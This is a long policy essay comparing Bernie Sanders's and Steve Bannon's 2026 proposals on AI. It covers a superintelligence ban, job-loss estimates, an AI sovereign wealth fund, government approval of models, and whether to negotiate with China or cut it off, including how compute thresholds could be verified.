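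Reason objects that the bill would punish companies for what a system might do, not for harm it has done. This is true, but it is weaker as a criticism than it sounds, because governments already license nuclear plants and test new drugs before anyone gets hurt. A law that applied only after a superintelligent system had done its damage would be useless if Sanders is right about the damage. The breadth of the precursor list is a stronger objection. A trait that "could lead to" superintelligence is a very loose standard for a crime with a 20-year sentence, and the bill mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, only once and without defining it.

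Sanders's general reply is that the possible loss is too large to risk. On a call with reporters on September 23, he compared the catastrophe he feared to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that in a Senate speech in early December he accepted that some people would call him an alarmist and that the experts' fears might turn out to be "misplaced". He said he would "rather be safe than sorry". This is a reasonable answer to someone who doubts the danger, but it doesn't answer Marcus, who could make the same argument for a ban that lifts when developers prove their systems safe.

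Casar has replied to the charge of overreach in more detail, telling reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He added that letting companies set safety limits according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". In an interview released on November 11, he suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, though he pointed to the broader bill when asked how such a ban would work. A narrower bill would still need the definition that the present one lacks. The sponsors have responded to the concern that the United States would be left behind by proposing to seek international agreements, including the treaty with China that Sanders requested at the assembly.

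### Jobs: the evidence and the remedies

Much of Sanders's evidence that AI will destroy jobs comes from people who have made fortunes in technology. In his Wall Street Journal op-ed, he quoted Elon Musk as saying that AI and robots "will replace all jobs" and Bill Gates as saying that people won't be needed "for most things". He then asked how people would earn a living, a question he had also raised on CNN in December 2025. eWeek's *Bernie Sanders Sounds Alarm on AI, Calls Out Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos* (2025) reported his complaint that Congress had not had "one serious word of discussion" about it. There is some tension in relying on these men, because Sanders distrusts what AI billionaires say about their motives and safety plans but accepts their forecasts about jobs, which also make their products sound powerful.

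Sanders's best-known figure is an estimate that up to 97 million U.S. jobs could be lost in ten years, about three in five of the country's roughly 160 million. His staff on the Senate health and labor committee (HELP) published the ChatGPT-based estimate on October 6, 2025.

The staff looked at the 20 workforces that ChatGPT rated most exposed, according to The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation*. In 15 of them, more than half the jobs could disappear, according to Fox 29's *Senate report warns AI could eliminate 100M American jobs in next decade*. Sanders listed some of the results in a statement reprinted in Information for Practice's *As big tech oligarchs wage war on workers* (2025): 89% of fast-food workers, 65% of teaching assistants, 64% of accountants, 47% of truck drivers and 40% of registered nurses.

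These percentages look far more precise than they are, and they leave out most of what employers would consider. A restaurant owner who wants to replace a cook has to buy a robot that works, keep it running and still save money. Nurses lift and wash patients and notice when someone looks worse than an hour ago, so replacing 40% of them would take great progress in robotics as well as software. Even a sympathetic article in Fast Company (2025) called the total "provocative and contestable".

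Sanders has responded to such doubts by suggesting that the number is too low. "I am afraid it may be an underestimate," he said when the report came out, but he gave no other calculation to support this. At the assembly he used the much more cautious phrase "tens of millions of jobs".

The Remote Labor Index now gives Sanders better evidence than his own report does. It measures how much paid work AI can do to a professional standard, and that figure rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months. The index covers only projects that people can complete on a computer, so it supports his worry about accountants more than his worry about fast-food workers. It also can't show how many people employers will dismiss, since clients sometimes order more work when it becomes cheaper.

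The Senate HELP Committee's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025) also argues, without relying on ChatGPT, that workers gained little from earlier technology. It reports that since 1973 productivity has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's real wages have fallen by nearly $30 a week. Sanders sees no reason to expect workers to gain more from AI unless the law changes.

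The report's remedies follow from that history. Particle.news' *Senate Staff Report Warns AI Could Displace Nearly 100 Million U.S. Jobs* lists a 32-hour workweek with no loss of pay, a federal minimum wage of $17 an hour, stronger overtime protections and ownership stakes for workers. Fox 29 also lists a "robot tax" on companies that replace people with technology. The summary of the superintelligence bill includes none of these, so they would need separate laws.

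The shorter week is the most ambitious of them. Someone who earns $1,000 for 40 hours makes $25 an hour. The same pay for 32 hours is $31.25 an hour, or 25% more. If AI lets that person produce 25% more per hour, the employer gets the same output for the same money and the worker gains a day off. Sanders wants the gains from AI to take this form. But in a job where AI has not raised output, the employer pays more for the same work.

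The main economic objection is that a higher minimum wage and a shorter week both make people more expensive relative to machines, so they could speed up the replacement that Sanders wants to slow down. A robot tax would discourage replacement, but it would be difficult to enforce. It would clearly apply to a firm that dismisses 50 clerks and buys software, but a new competitor that never hired any clerks might owe nothing because, on paper, it has replaced nobody.

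Sanders usually answers economic objections by arguing about what technology is for. When he defended slower AI development on CNN, he said technology's core purpose should be to improve human life, not just to raise corporate profits. That principle doesn't settle whether a 32-hour week would save or eliminate jobs. The package also has a gap, because a shorter week, a higher minimum wage and better overtime pay help people who have jobs, and Sanders warns that tens of millions of people won't have them.

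### A public stake in the AI companies

The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would give money to everyone, employed or not. A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns. Sanders previewed the idea in the Senate on June 1, 2026, and introduced the bill on June 18. According to Thomson Reuters, he said he wanted a one-time 50% tax on the companies' stock because it was "far more valuable" than their profits.

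The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI-related activities. The Trusted Professional, a publication for accountants, lists AI data centers, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics among these activities. Companies would pay in stock or other equity rather than cash, in an amount equal to half of their outstanding ownership interests. A $200 million threshold is low for a bill aimed at the "largest" AI companies. Because the full tax would apply as soon as a company crossed it, a growing company would have a good reason to keep its AI receipts just below the threshold or to split in two.

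The shares would go into a fund that Sanders values at $7 trillion, implying the companies are together worth about $14 trillion. An independent seven-member commission would manage the fund and hold the voting shares, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). The votes matter to Sanders as much as the money. According to Fortune (2026), he presented the bill to reporters on June 18 as a way to give Americans a more direct say. A shareholder with half the votes could block a merger or refuse to re-elect a reckless board.

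The fund would pay every American a dividend each year, and Roll Call (2026) reports that it would also support education, health care and housing. The Center Square puts the dividend at more than $1,000 a person, which most families would welcome but which would not replace a lost salary. Paying $1,000 to each of the country's about 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, or nearly 5% of the fund. Companies that reinvest their earnings pay no dividends to shareholders, so the commission might have to sell stock to raise the money, and each sale would reduce the public's votes.

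Sanders justifies taking the stock by pointing out that companies trained their AI models on books, songs, photographs and conversations created by millions of other people, mostly without paying them. In June 1 remarks quoted by Thomson Reuters, he said that AI draws on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and that everyone should therefore share in the wealth. He also argues that the idea is well tested. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says that more than 100 sovereign wealth funds exist, "from Norway to Alaska".

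The comparison is only partly convincing. Norway and Alaska built their funds on oil revenue, and their governments had clear legal claims to much of that oil before anyone drilled for it. The United States does not own the books and songs used to train the models. Many belong to individual writers and musicians, who might reasonably ask why the compensation should go to the public rather than to them.

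Critics have focused on the economic effects. One policy analyst told The Center Square that the plan was "nutty", and others said that it would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The second criticism is more serious, because a one-time tax on stock works only if the companies can still be taxed when it falls due, and Congress would debate it for months beforehand, giving them time to leave. Investors might also expect a government that had taken half of a company's shares to take more later, and would then pay less for the remaining shares.

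In the same press release, Sanders also addressed the worry that the stock might lose value, saying that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. But the public would own half the stock, so if AI shares fell by 40%, the $7 trillion fund would shrink to $4.2 trillion and the dividends would probably shrink too.

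Sanders's superintelligence bill could cause such a fall. Investors value AI companies largely for their expected future sales, and the bill would cut those expectations sharply by pausing every system above 10^25 operations and banning precursors. Sanders published the $7 trillion estimate in June, almost three months before he proposed the ban. If Congress passed both bills, the public would own half of an industry that had just lost much of its value, and the seven commissioners would have a financial reason to want the pause to end early.

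## Bannon's proposals for restraining the AI companies

At the assembly, Bannon wanted Trump to restrain the AI companies because he expected legislation to come too late. Stan reports that he told the audience it would "have to be executive action". He wanted the United States to cut China off from American AI first and then regulate companies at home. In the remarks that Curi and Shepard and Birnbaum quote, he didn't explain what a presidential order would require OpenAI or Anthropic to do.

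Bannon has been more specific on other occasions. In March 2026 he endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and in May he signed a letter asking Trump to require government approval of powerful AI models. He also signed the separate statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. These positions fall well short of calling for a full stop to AI.

Bannon also doesn't object to using new technology himself. In The Harvard Salient's *An interview with Steve Bannon*, he recalled how well Trump's most devoted supporters had used Facebook in 2016, and said a movement has to be "leading edge in the age of the algorithm".

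### Approval before release

Bannon was among more than 60 Trump supporters who signed the open letter in the week of May 18, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Humans First, an advocacy group that one of his former podcast correspondents helped start, organized the letter. The signers wanted an executive order requiring safety tests of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, before their release. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute among the signers, so someone from the institute backed Bannon's main domestic demand four months before the assembly. Brendan Steinhauser also signed, and later asked for something "more measured" than Sanders's bill.

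Straight Arrow News describes the demand as testing, evaluation, vetting and government approval. Approval would change the most. AI companies already test their own models, and if the government required only a test, a company could still release a model that did badly. Under an approval rule, the company would need an official's permission first. Bannon stressed this part when he told Axios that "we must have mandatory testing and government approval". The industry has offered less. Shepard and Birnbaum report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in his September essay, asked for transparency rules and encouraged outside audits. An audit can show that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't stop the company from releasing it.

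The proposal has a large gap, however, because some dangers arise before release, as in the Hugging Face hack. A company could also build a superintelligent system and use it in-house for research without asking for approval. Sanders's bill covers this case by regulating development. Bannon presumably wants to restrict development too, since he has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, but he would need a different rule.

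Bannon and Sanders may also disagree about how long such a prohibition should last, since Sanders wants a permanent one and the declaration Bannon signed would allow it to end.

The declaration's clauses on developers' liability and criminal penalties are also the best evidence of Bannon's views on legal responsibility, though summaries sometimes make them sound harsher than they are. AI Productivity's *Pro-Human AI Declaration Unites Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Against AI Monopolies* describes a demand for criminal penalties for executives "whose systems cause harm". The clause covers only catastrophic harm and prohibited systems aimed at children. Bannon probably wants executives to face personal consequences, but he endorsed only the declaration's "spirit", so his signature doesn't show which consequences he supports or for what conduct.

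Bannon shares the declaration's opposition to AI monopolies, but he does not say how the government should act against them in the speech, the letter or the podcast remarks discussed here. It could sue under antitrust law, force a company to sell a division or block mergers. Bannon is on the air for hours every week, so he may well have been more specific on another day.

Bannon evidently wants the states to keep their power to regulate AI while the federal government adds a test of its own. In an episode of *War Room* quoted in Raw Story's *'Dangerous'*, he feared that Trump was about to stop the states from regulating AI. He complained that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involved more restrictions than developing "the most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind". Trump later signed orders aimed at state restrictions.

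### "This is not capitalism"

Bannon calls himself an economic nationalist, meaning that he thinks the government should protect American workers from global corporations. He does not see this as hostile to business. "I'm a capitalist," he said on his podcast, before describing the AI boom as "corporatism and crony capitalism". Corporatism here means that government and large companies run the economy together for their mutual benefit.

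Bannon was attacking the administration's pledge to put billions of dollars into powering AI infrastructure, according to ABC News reporting in AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns his agenda will 'crush the working class'*. His line at the assembly about socializing the risk follows from the same argument. As he sees it, the public helps pay for the boom, workers lose their jobs to it, and taxpayers pay again if the companies need a bailout, while the owners keep the profits. He also warned Republicans that doubling down on AI would hurt them badly in the 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential election.

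Bannon's argument depends on his belief that technology executives have captured the White House. On January 17, 2025, three days before Trump's second inauguration, he learned during his morning broadcast that extreme cold would move the ceremony indoors. *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (Inskeep, 2025) recounts that Bannon suggested, as a joke or a hunch, that the real purpose was to protect the technology billionaires who were to sit behind Trump. "Just because the oligarchs are there," he said. "They're too tender." The cold was sufficient reason to move the ceremony.

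By May 2026, Bannon had better evidence for his account of who influences the president. In the same week as the letter, Trump backed out of signing an executive order on AI that many people in Washington had considered settled, and Fortune credited technology billionaires with changing his mind. This also weakens Bannon's plan, which relies on Trump to overrule those billionaires.

Bannon also distrusts the executives personally. In June 2025 he called them "the four horsemen of the apocalypse", naming Amodei, Musk and Altman, and described those building AI as "the most irresponsible people", according to Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025). When Sanders announced his superintelligence bill, he wrote that if company leaders admit they are losing control, it is "irresponsible for society" to let them continue, Axios reported. Sanders's argument would apply even if the executives meant well,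 whereas Bannon's criticism could be answered by putting better people in charge of AI, although he also wants binding rules.

Like Sanders, Bannon accepts the industry's account of how powerful AI will become. In the same June 2025 remarks, he noted that the executives were comparing this period to the Big Bang and predicted "the most fundamental radical transformation in all human history". If the executives are exaggerating to attract investors, he is repeating their exaggeration.

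Bannon's audience also has religious reasons to be suspicious of AI. Fortune reports that many religious Christians see it as a kind of "false god". Bannon's horsemen come from the Book of Revelation, and some of the religious imagery comes from the industry itself. Musk said in 2014 that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". Salon notes that right-wing critics of AI also bring up Musk's old social media profile picture, in which he wore armor with a sigil of Baphomet, a figure associated with the occult.

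Bannon's moral objection also covers technologies that could change human beings. He told The Harvard Salient that artificial general intelligence, robotics, gene editing, quantum computing and advanced chip design were converging on a "singularity". The word usually means a point after which technology changes too fast for people to understand or control. He also spent years on *War Room* discussing transhumanism, the idea that people are merging with their machines.

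Here again, Bannon names a target but proposes no measure against it. A rule about testing AI models would do nothing about gene editing, and it might not do much to stop AI from replacing people. A model could pass every safety test and still take over the work of a million clerks, and passing would probably help it sell. If replacing people is wrong in itself, the government would need to limit what companies may use AI for, and the May demand for testing and approval doesn't go that far.

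These arguments appeal to different parts of the right. The Daily Signal's *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon* recounts a January 2026 *War Room* segment in which a reporter named Mitchell told Bannon that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention. One, led by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wanted to speed up AI. Mitchell described the other three as united against that coalition: populists worried about jobs and manufacturing, a national security coalition worried about China, and a pro-family coalition worried about suicides linked to AI. Bannon has something to offer each of these three, but a parent who wants safer chatbots doesn't necessarily want a federal office to approve every powerful model.

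### Humans First and Joe Allen

Humans First began posting on social media at the end of February 2026. Its first post shared a TIME article about opponents of AI that profiled Joe Allen, one of the group's founders. Allen had talked about transhumanism with Bannon for five years as a correspondent on *War Room*, and he left the show to help start the group. The newsletter Spitfire News, which reported on one of the group's meetings in March, describes him as a Trump voter who is "ardently, aggressively" opposed to AI.

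Bannon has promoted the group and signed its letter. On *War Room*, Allen advertised its tour of public meetings, and Bannon told listeners that Allen, his former correspondent, had spent months working quietly with "major players" in the AI industry. The tour started with meetings in four Florida cities in the first week of March. Its Florida director, Alice Rothbauer, was vice chair of a county Republican party. Amy Kremer directed the group's work with conservatives, and The Decoder later called her its chair. She co-founded Women for Trump and helped organize the rally in Washington on January 6, 2021.

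More than fifty people came to the Manhattan meeting, held in a church on the Upper West Side, in the district where AI companies were spending millions to defeat Alex Bores. All three organizers who spoke had backgrounds in left-wing organizing, someone mentioned Sanders, and Allen sat in a back corner without speaking. Straight Arrow News calls Humans First a conservative group, which fits the May letter but not the Manhattan meeting. The organizers call the group nonpartisan, and its director for outreach to the left, Alexander McCoy, said the fight had given him "weird bedfellows".

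The group has two demands that go beyond testing:

- It asks politicians to pledge not to take money from "Big AI". The pledge covers 11 companies, including Palantir, Anthropic and OpenAI, and people who have invested more than $150 million in them.
- In Florida it supported Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI Bill of Rights, which would bar children from having accounts with companion chatbots unless a parent agreed. The bill passed the state senate, but the speaker of the house would not hold a vote. Kremer led a group to his office to protest.

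Conservatives and liberals can both object that the Florida bill would require a company to check everyone's age to keep children off a service, which may mean that adults must upload identity documents. Thieves have already stolen such records from tens of thousands of people. At the Manhattan meeting, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them. When Spitfire News asked Allen about the objection to age checks, he dismissed it with an obscenity, although his movement distrusts technology companies with personal data.

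Critics also ask who is behind Humans First. An organizer said the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, incubated the group before it became independent. POLITICO had earlier reported that people in the technology industry funded the center, and that some critics regarded it and similar groups as a "smokescreen" for the largest AI companies. The center disputed this. The charge is not very convincing for Humans First, because a front for those companies would be unlikely to ask politicians to refuse their money. But the group calls itself grassroots, which is only partly true given the help it received at the start.

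Allen does not defend the president's record on AI, and told Spitfire News that he supports Trump for other reasons. He said AI is splitting Trump's base and saw a similar split on the left, with anti-establishment voters in both camps turning against AI at the same time.

### Workers and wealth: Bannon beside Sanders

Bannon and Sanders describe the economic danger in similar terms, but Sanders has attached far more policy to it.

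| Problem | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Workers whom AI replaces or weakens | A 32-hour week without loss of pay, a $17 minimum wage, a robot tax and ownership stakes for workers | Warns that AI could "crush the working class"; names no measure in the statements discussed here |
| Concentrated ownership | A one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock, paid into a public fund with voting rights and yearly dividends | Attacks "crony capitalism" and has endorsed a principle against AI monopolies; names no way to enforce it |
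| Losses if the boom fails | Says the companies, not the government, would bear them | Objects to bailouts |
| Company money in elections | Asks executives to stop funding super PACs against candidates who favor strict rules | Humans First, his allies' group, asks politicians to refuse the money |

Sanders and Bannon differ most on ownership. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders said the public would have "50% representation on every major AI company", so that its representatives could tell the owners "sorry, you can't do that". Bannon also wants officials to be able to refuse, but from outside the company and only for its most powerful models. An outside regulator has no shares to protect. Public directors would see a harmful plan earlier than a regulator would, but the fund they answered to would lose money if they stopped a profitable one.

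Bannon's criticism of corporatism seems to apply to the Sanders fund, since the government would become the largest shareholder in the companies it was supposed to restrain. Approving models, however, would not redistribute any money. If every AI company passed its tests and none needed a bailout, the people Bannon calls oligarchs could end up just as rich as they would have been without his proposals.

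The closest thing to an answer for workers is the populist program that Mitchell described on his show, which aims to protect jobs and rebuild American manufacturing. That could help a laid-off machinist, but it offers little to an accountant or a paralegal, and the owner of a new factory would have the same reasons as anyone else to buy robots. The omission is surprising because Bannon has warned people around Trump about job losses since at least the spring of 2026. Sanders's remedies have serious problems too, but they at least give workers who expect to lose their jobs something to vote for.

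### Objections from the right

Many Republicans would prefer less regulation of AI. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wants light federal regulation and no separate state rules, according to Straight Arrow News. His SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for waivers from existing federal regulations so they could test new products without obeying rules that predate the technology. Bannon's letter, by contrast, would keep a powerful new model off the market until the government allowed its release.

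A conservative who agrees with Cruz has good reasons to worry about the letter, though Cruz was not answering Bannon. Officials could delay a model because they disliked its politics or its owner. The approval power would also pass to the next president, who might be a Democrat. Large companies can pay for lawyers and withstand long delays more easily than new ones can, so the rule might protect the firms that Bannon wants to weaken. He could reduce that last problem by exempting smaller models, which the letter already suggests by focusing on the most powerful systems.

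Republican leaders make a different argument, based on speed. On the day of the assembly, House Speaker Mike Johnson repeated his warning against a moratorium. Trump had rejected new federal guardrails the day before, partly for the sake of the economy. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* describes Trump's policy as removing roadblocks, through orders that speed up data centers, promote exports of American AI and discourage state restrictions. Johnson's warning applies more to Sanders's pause than to Bannon's approval rule, because Bannon's rule would let companies keep developing models while they waited for approval. Bannon's answer to concerns about China is to cut it off before regulating at home.

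Bannon comes closest to a reply on government control when he compares AI companies with nail salons. The comparison works better as a complaint about priorities than as an argument for licensing AI. It is strange to license manicurists but let the makers of a technology that might be catastrophic police themselves. However, Bannon also mentioned hair braiding, which libertarians have long used as an example of licensing that governments should abolish. An inspector also knows what a clean salon looks like, whereas researchers still disagree about how to tell whether an advanced AI model is safe.

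Bannon's attack on corporatism is a better reply. If the government is already helping the companies with infrastructure and might rescue them in a crisis, conservatives can't defend the present arrangement as a free market. They would be choosing whether to attach conditions to that help. This argument justifies some conditions, though it doesn't show that approval of each model should be one of them.

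The lack of detail is harder to excuse. Someone would have to decide which models need approval, which agency tests them, what counts as failing and how long a company must wait. Straight Arrow News's account of the letter covers none of this. Sanders's loosely worded bill at least sets a computing threshold and creates a department. Bannon complained at the assembly that a law would be too complicated to write quickly, but officials writing an executive order would face the same complications.

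Bannon's allies could fairly answer that an open letter is a demand, not a draft regulation, and that a short demand is easier to sign. He told Axios in May that the letter "takes us next level", which is reasonable if he was comparing it with complaining on a podcast. To get any further, he would need officials who could turn "testing and approval" into a rule and a president willing to sign it.

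## Whether to negotiate with China or cut it off

At the assembly on September 15, Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese leader Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted the United States to "quarantine every aspect" of AI from China's ruling Communist Party "today" and turn to domestic regulation afterward. Both requests were timely because Xi was due at the White House nine days later.

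Sanders and Bannon disagree about China because they disagree about where the danger lies. Sanders mainly fears the technology itself, a danger that gives rival governments a common interest in stopping it. Bannon shares that fear but also fears what the Chinese government would do with the technology.

### The argument for a treaty

Sanders argues that a superintelligent system might be impossible to control. It would then endanger the country that built it as much as that country's rivals, so winning the race would make nobody safer. If only one country stopped, the other could still build such a system, so both have to stop, and each needs a way to check that the other has. Bannon accepts that superintelligence is dangerous, since he signed a statement calling for its prohibition, but his demand for a quarantine implies that he doesn't accept Beijing as a partner in such a prohibition.

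Sanders had set out his steps in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* on May 11, 2026, just before Trump visited Beijing. He proposed that leading scientists from both countries share technical information and agree on "AI redlines" for dangerous behavior. The two governments would make sure AI models were safe and effective and make progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence, which he defined as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control.

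The pause he requested in September would be harder to negotiate. A government gives up little at first when it agrees not to build something that doesn't yet exist, but a pause on advanced AI would stop work that American and Chinese companies are doing now and expect to sell.

On April 29, Sanders had held a discussion at the Capitol with four researchers to try to show that cooperation with China was possible. Max Tegmark and David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, worked in North America. The other two were Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The newsletter Pekingnology published a transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

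Zeng told Sanders that scientists had no evidence yet that anyone could keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so. Xue said the international response had been weak because people are unsure what the risks are, the technology changes faster than the rules, and rivalry keeps the leading AI countries apart. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," he said. He proposed starting with "safe zones", such as safety standards and technical protocols, where both countries would gain.

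Zeng also mentioned a statement against superintelligence that he, Xue and Tegmark had all supported. It is almost certainly the one Bannon signed, which would mean he signed the same statement as two Beijing academics.

The meeting is good evidence that some Chinese experts share Sanders's fear, but weak evidence about their government. Xue and Zeng had worked together on a committee that wrote principles for governing AI in China, but neither could commit Beijing to anything. Xue also asked Americans to drop the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the two countries, and Beijing has other reasons to want that. According to *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, China was trying to prevent new American tariffs and export controls. After the same visit, however, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation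 on AI "promising".

Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Bessent argued that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. But someone would have to persuade China to follow even a global standard written entirely in Washington.

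### The Cold War precedent

Sanders's model is the arms control that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated. In 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 land-based missiles. Although the two governments deeply distrusted each other, each let the other's inspectors watch it destroy its missiles and, for years afterward, keep a permanent post outside one of its missile factories.

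AI would be harder to control by treaty. Unlike missiles, which are large and earn their owners nothing, AI models are files that someone can copy onto a few disks, and companies make money from them. By 1987, neither superpower could expect to win a nuclear war, but Trump believes that the United States is ahead in AI and that whoever wins AI wins everything else. The treaty also collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after years of accusing Russia of violating it.

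Conservatives tend to take a different lesson from Reagan, who built up American forces before he negotiated. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wants AI regulation, told Axios in April that the government must talk to China about AI "from a position of strength". Under that approach, the United States could sign a treaty but could not make the first concession.

### How inspectors could check a pause

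Training an advanced AI model is easier to monitor than most software development because it takes thousands of specialized chips, which come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is training. The developer would keep records that could prove to an inspector how it had produced that model, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips in large numbers. A snapshot that did not match the records would reveal training that the developer had not declared.

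The job's difficulty depends on how large a training run the treaty forbids. Sanders's superintelligence bill sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice training might use 40% of that. A thousand H100s would perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach the threshold in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or a little under ten months. The table extends the calculation to larger runs of the same length and assumes each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

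| Operations in the training run | H100 chips needed | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |

A satellite could find a site that draws 140 megawatts, roughly the electricity used by 100,000 American homes, while a 1.4-megawatt site could fit on one floor of an ordinary commercial building. The American government could enforce Sanders's threshold at home by demanding company records, but American inspectors would struggle to enforce it in China. A treaty with a higher threshold would be easier to verify but would cover fewer systems.

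Some problems would remain at any threshold. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold would permit stronger systems every year. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training. Each government would have to admit foreign inspectors to data centers that its own military might be using. Sanders's May statement does not mention inspection, although the scientists he wants to bring together would be the right people to work on it.

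### The argument for a cutoff

At the assembly, Bannon demanded "no chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology" and an end to the theft of that technology, but he did not give a plan. His demands assume that China's AI industry depends heavily on American products that it buys, smuggles or copies. If that is right, the United States is supplying the rival it says it fears, and it could slow China down without Beijing's consent.

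A cutoff would also weaken a familiar argument that AI companies make against regulation. Bannon complained to The Harvard Salient that "the oligarchs", to whom the country had "turned everything over", were now invoking the Chinese Communist Party's position in AI. If China fell far behind, that argument would be less convincing, and Washington could regulate the companies without hurrying. This is probably why Bannon wants to deal with China first, but Curi's account doesn't give his reason.

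Part of what Bannon wants has been American policy for years. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. A year later, it extended the controls to slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. Trump, whom Bannon supports, has since loosened the controls. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department issued a rule for such sales in January 2026. Bannon's "no chips" policy would reverse Trump's decision.

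Smuggling has weakened the controls further. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those were all H100s held by one company, they would be enough for the largest training run in the table. The range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor source of supply or a main one, but prosecutors have found large cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had shipped or tried to ship at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

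Chinese companies can also use American chips by renting them abroad, which an export rule covering only shipments to China does not prevent. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held the data for training a model on rented machines there.

Bannon's phrase "free ride" fits distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and has campaigned for export controls, so it had reasons to publicize the charge. Chip controls would not stop distillation. To prevent it, American companies would have to check who their customers were,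 and even then a customer in a third country could pass the answers on.

A quarantine also wouldn't address the danger that Bannon and Sanders agree on, which is that an American company could build a system it cannot control. Dealing with China first makes this worse, because the government could never be sure it had stopped all chip smuggling, and the AI companies could ask it to postpone domestic rules until it had. Meanwhile, those companies would no longer face their main foreign competitors. Bannon may not mean that domestic rules must wait, since in May he signed the letter asking Trump for government approval of powerful models.

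### Johnson's objection and the size of the gap

House Speaker Mike Johnson's objection applies to both men. He told CNN on the weekend before the assembly that a moratorium was impossible "because China will overlap us". He also objected to hasty regulation more generally, telling reporters, according to NPR, that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Many Republicans share this view. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, predicted in March that if the Chinese won the AI race, they would "seize the moment and dominate us", according to *Sen. Banks on AI* (2026), from his office.

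How strong the objection is depends on how far Chinese developers are behind American ones. Johnson has a point if the best publicly available Chinese models trail the best American ones by three months. If American developers stopped and Chinese ones continued at the same speed, China would catch up three months later, while the pause in Sanders's bill could last for years.

But China's speed may depend on America's. If the companies that Anthropic accused of distillation have kept up partly by copying, they would slow down once American companies stopped producing better models to copy. They would still have their own engineers, and outsiders can't tell how much of the companies' progress comes from those engineers' work. A comparison of public models also leaves out any unreleased models in either country. If the unreleased American models are far ahead of the Chinese ones, the United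 States has more than three months.

A three-month gap would also weaken Bannon's case, because the first broad chip controls are already four years old. He could reply that smuggling, rented chips and Trump's sales had undermined them. If so, stricter enforcement would widen the gap. But Chinese engineers may also have learned to manage with fewer and weaker chips, and enforcement would then widen it much less. Even a six-month gap would give Washington little time for the kind of law that Bannon called "enormously complicated".

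His demand is also difficult to apply to open models, which their developers publish for anyone to download, including people in China. A government that meant to quarantine "every aspect" of AI would have to stop American companies from publishing such models. American universities and small businesses that use them would then have to pay for closed models or use Chinese open ones.

For Sanders, a small gap would be a reason to want a treaty, because if the United States paused alone, others would soon be doing the most advanced work. A small gap might also make a treaty slightly easier to reach, since a country only three months behind would have less reason than one years behind to suspect that a pause was meant to keep it behind.

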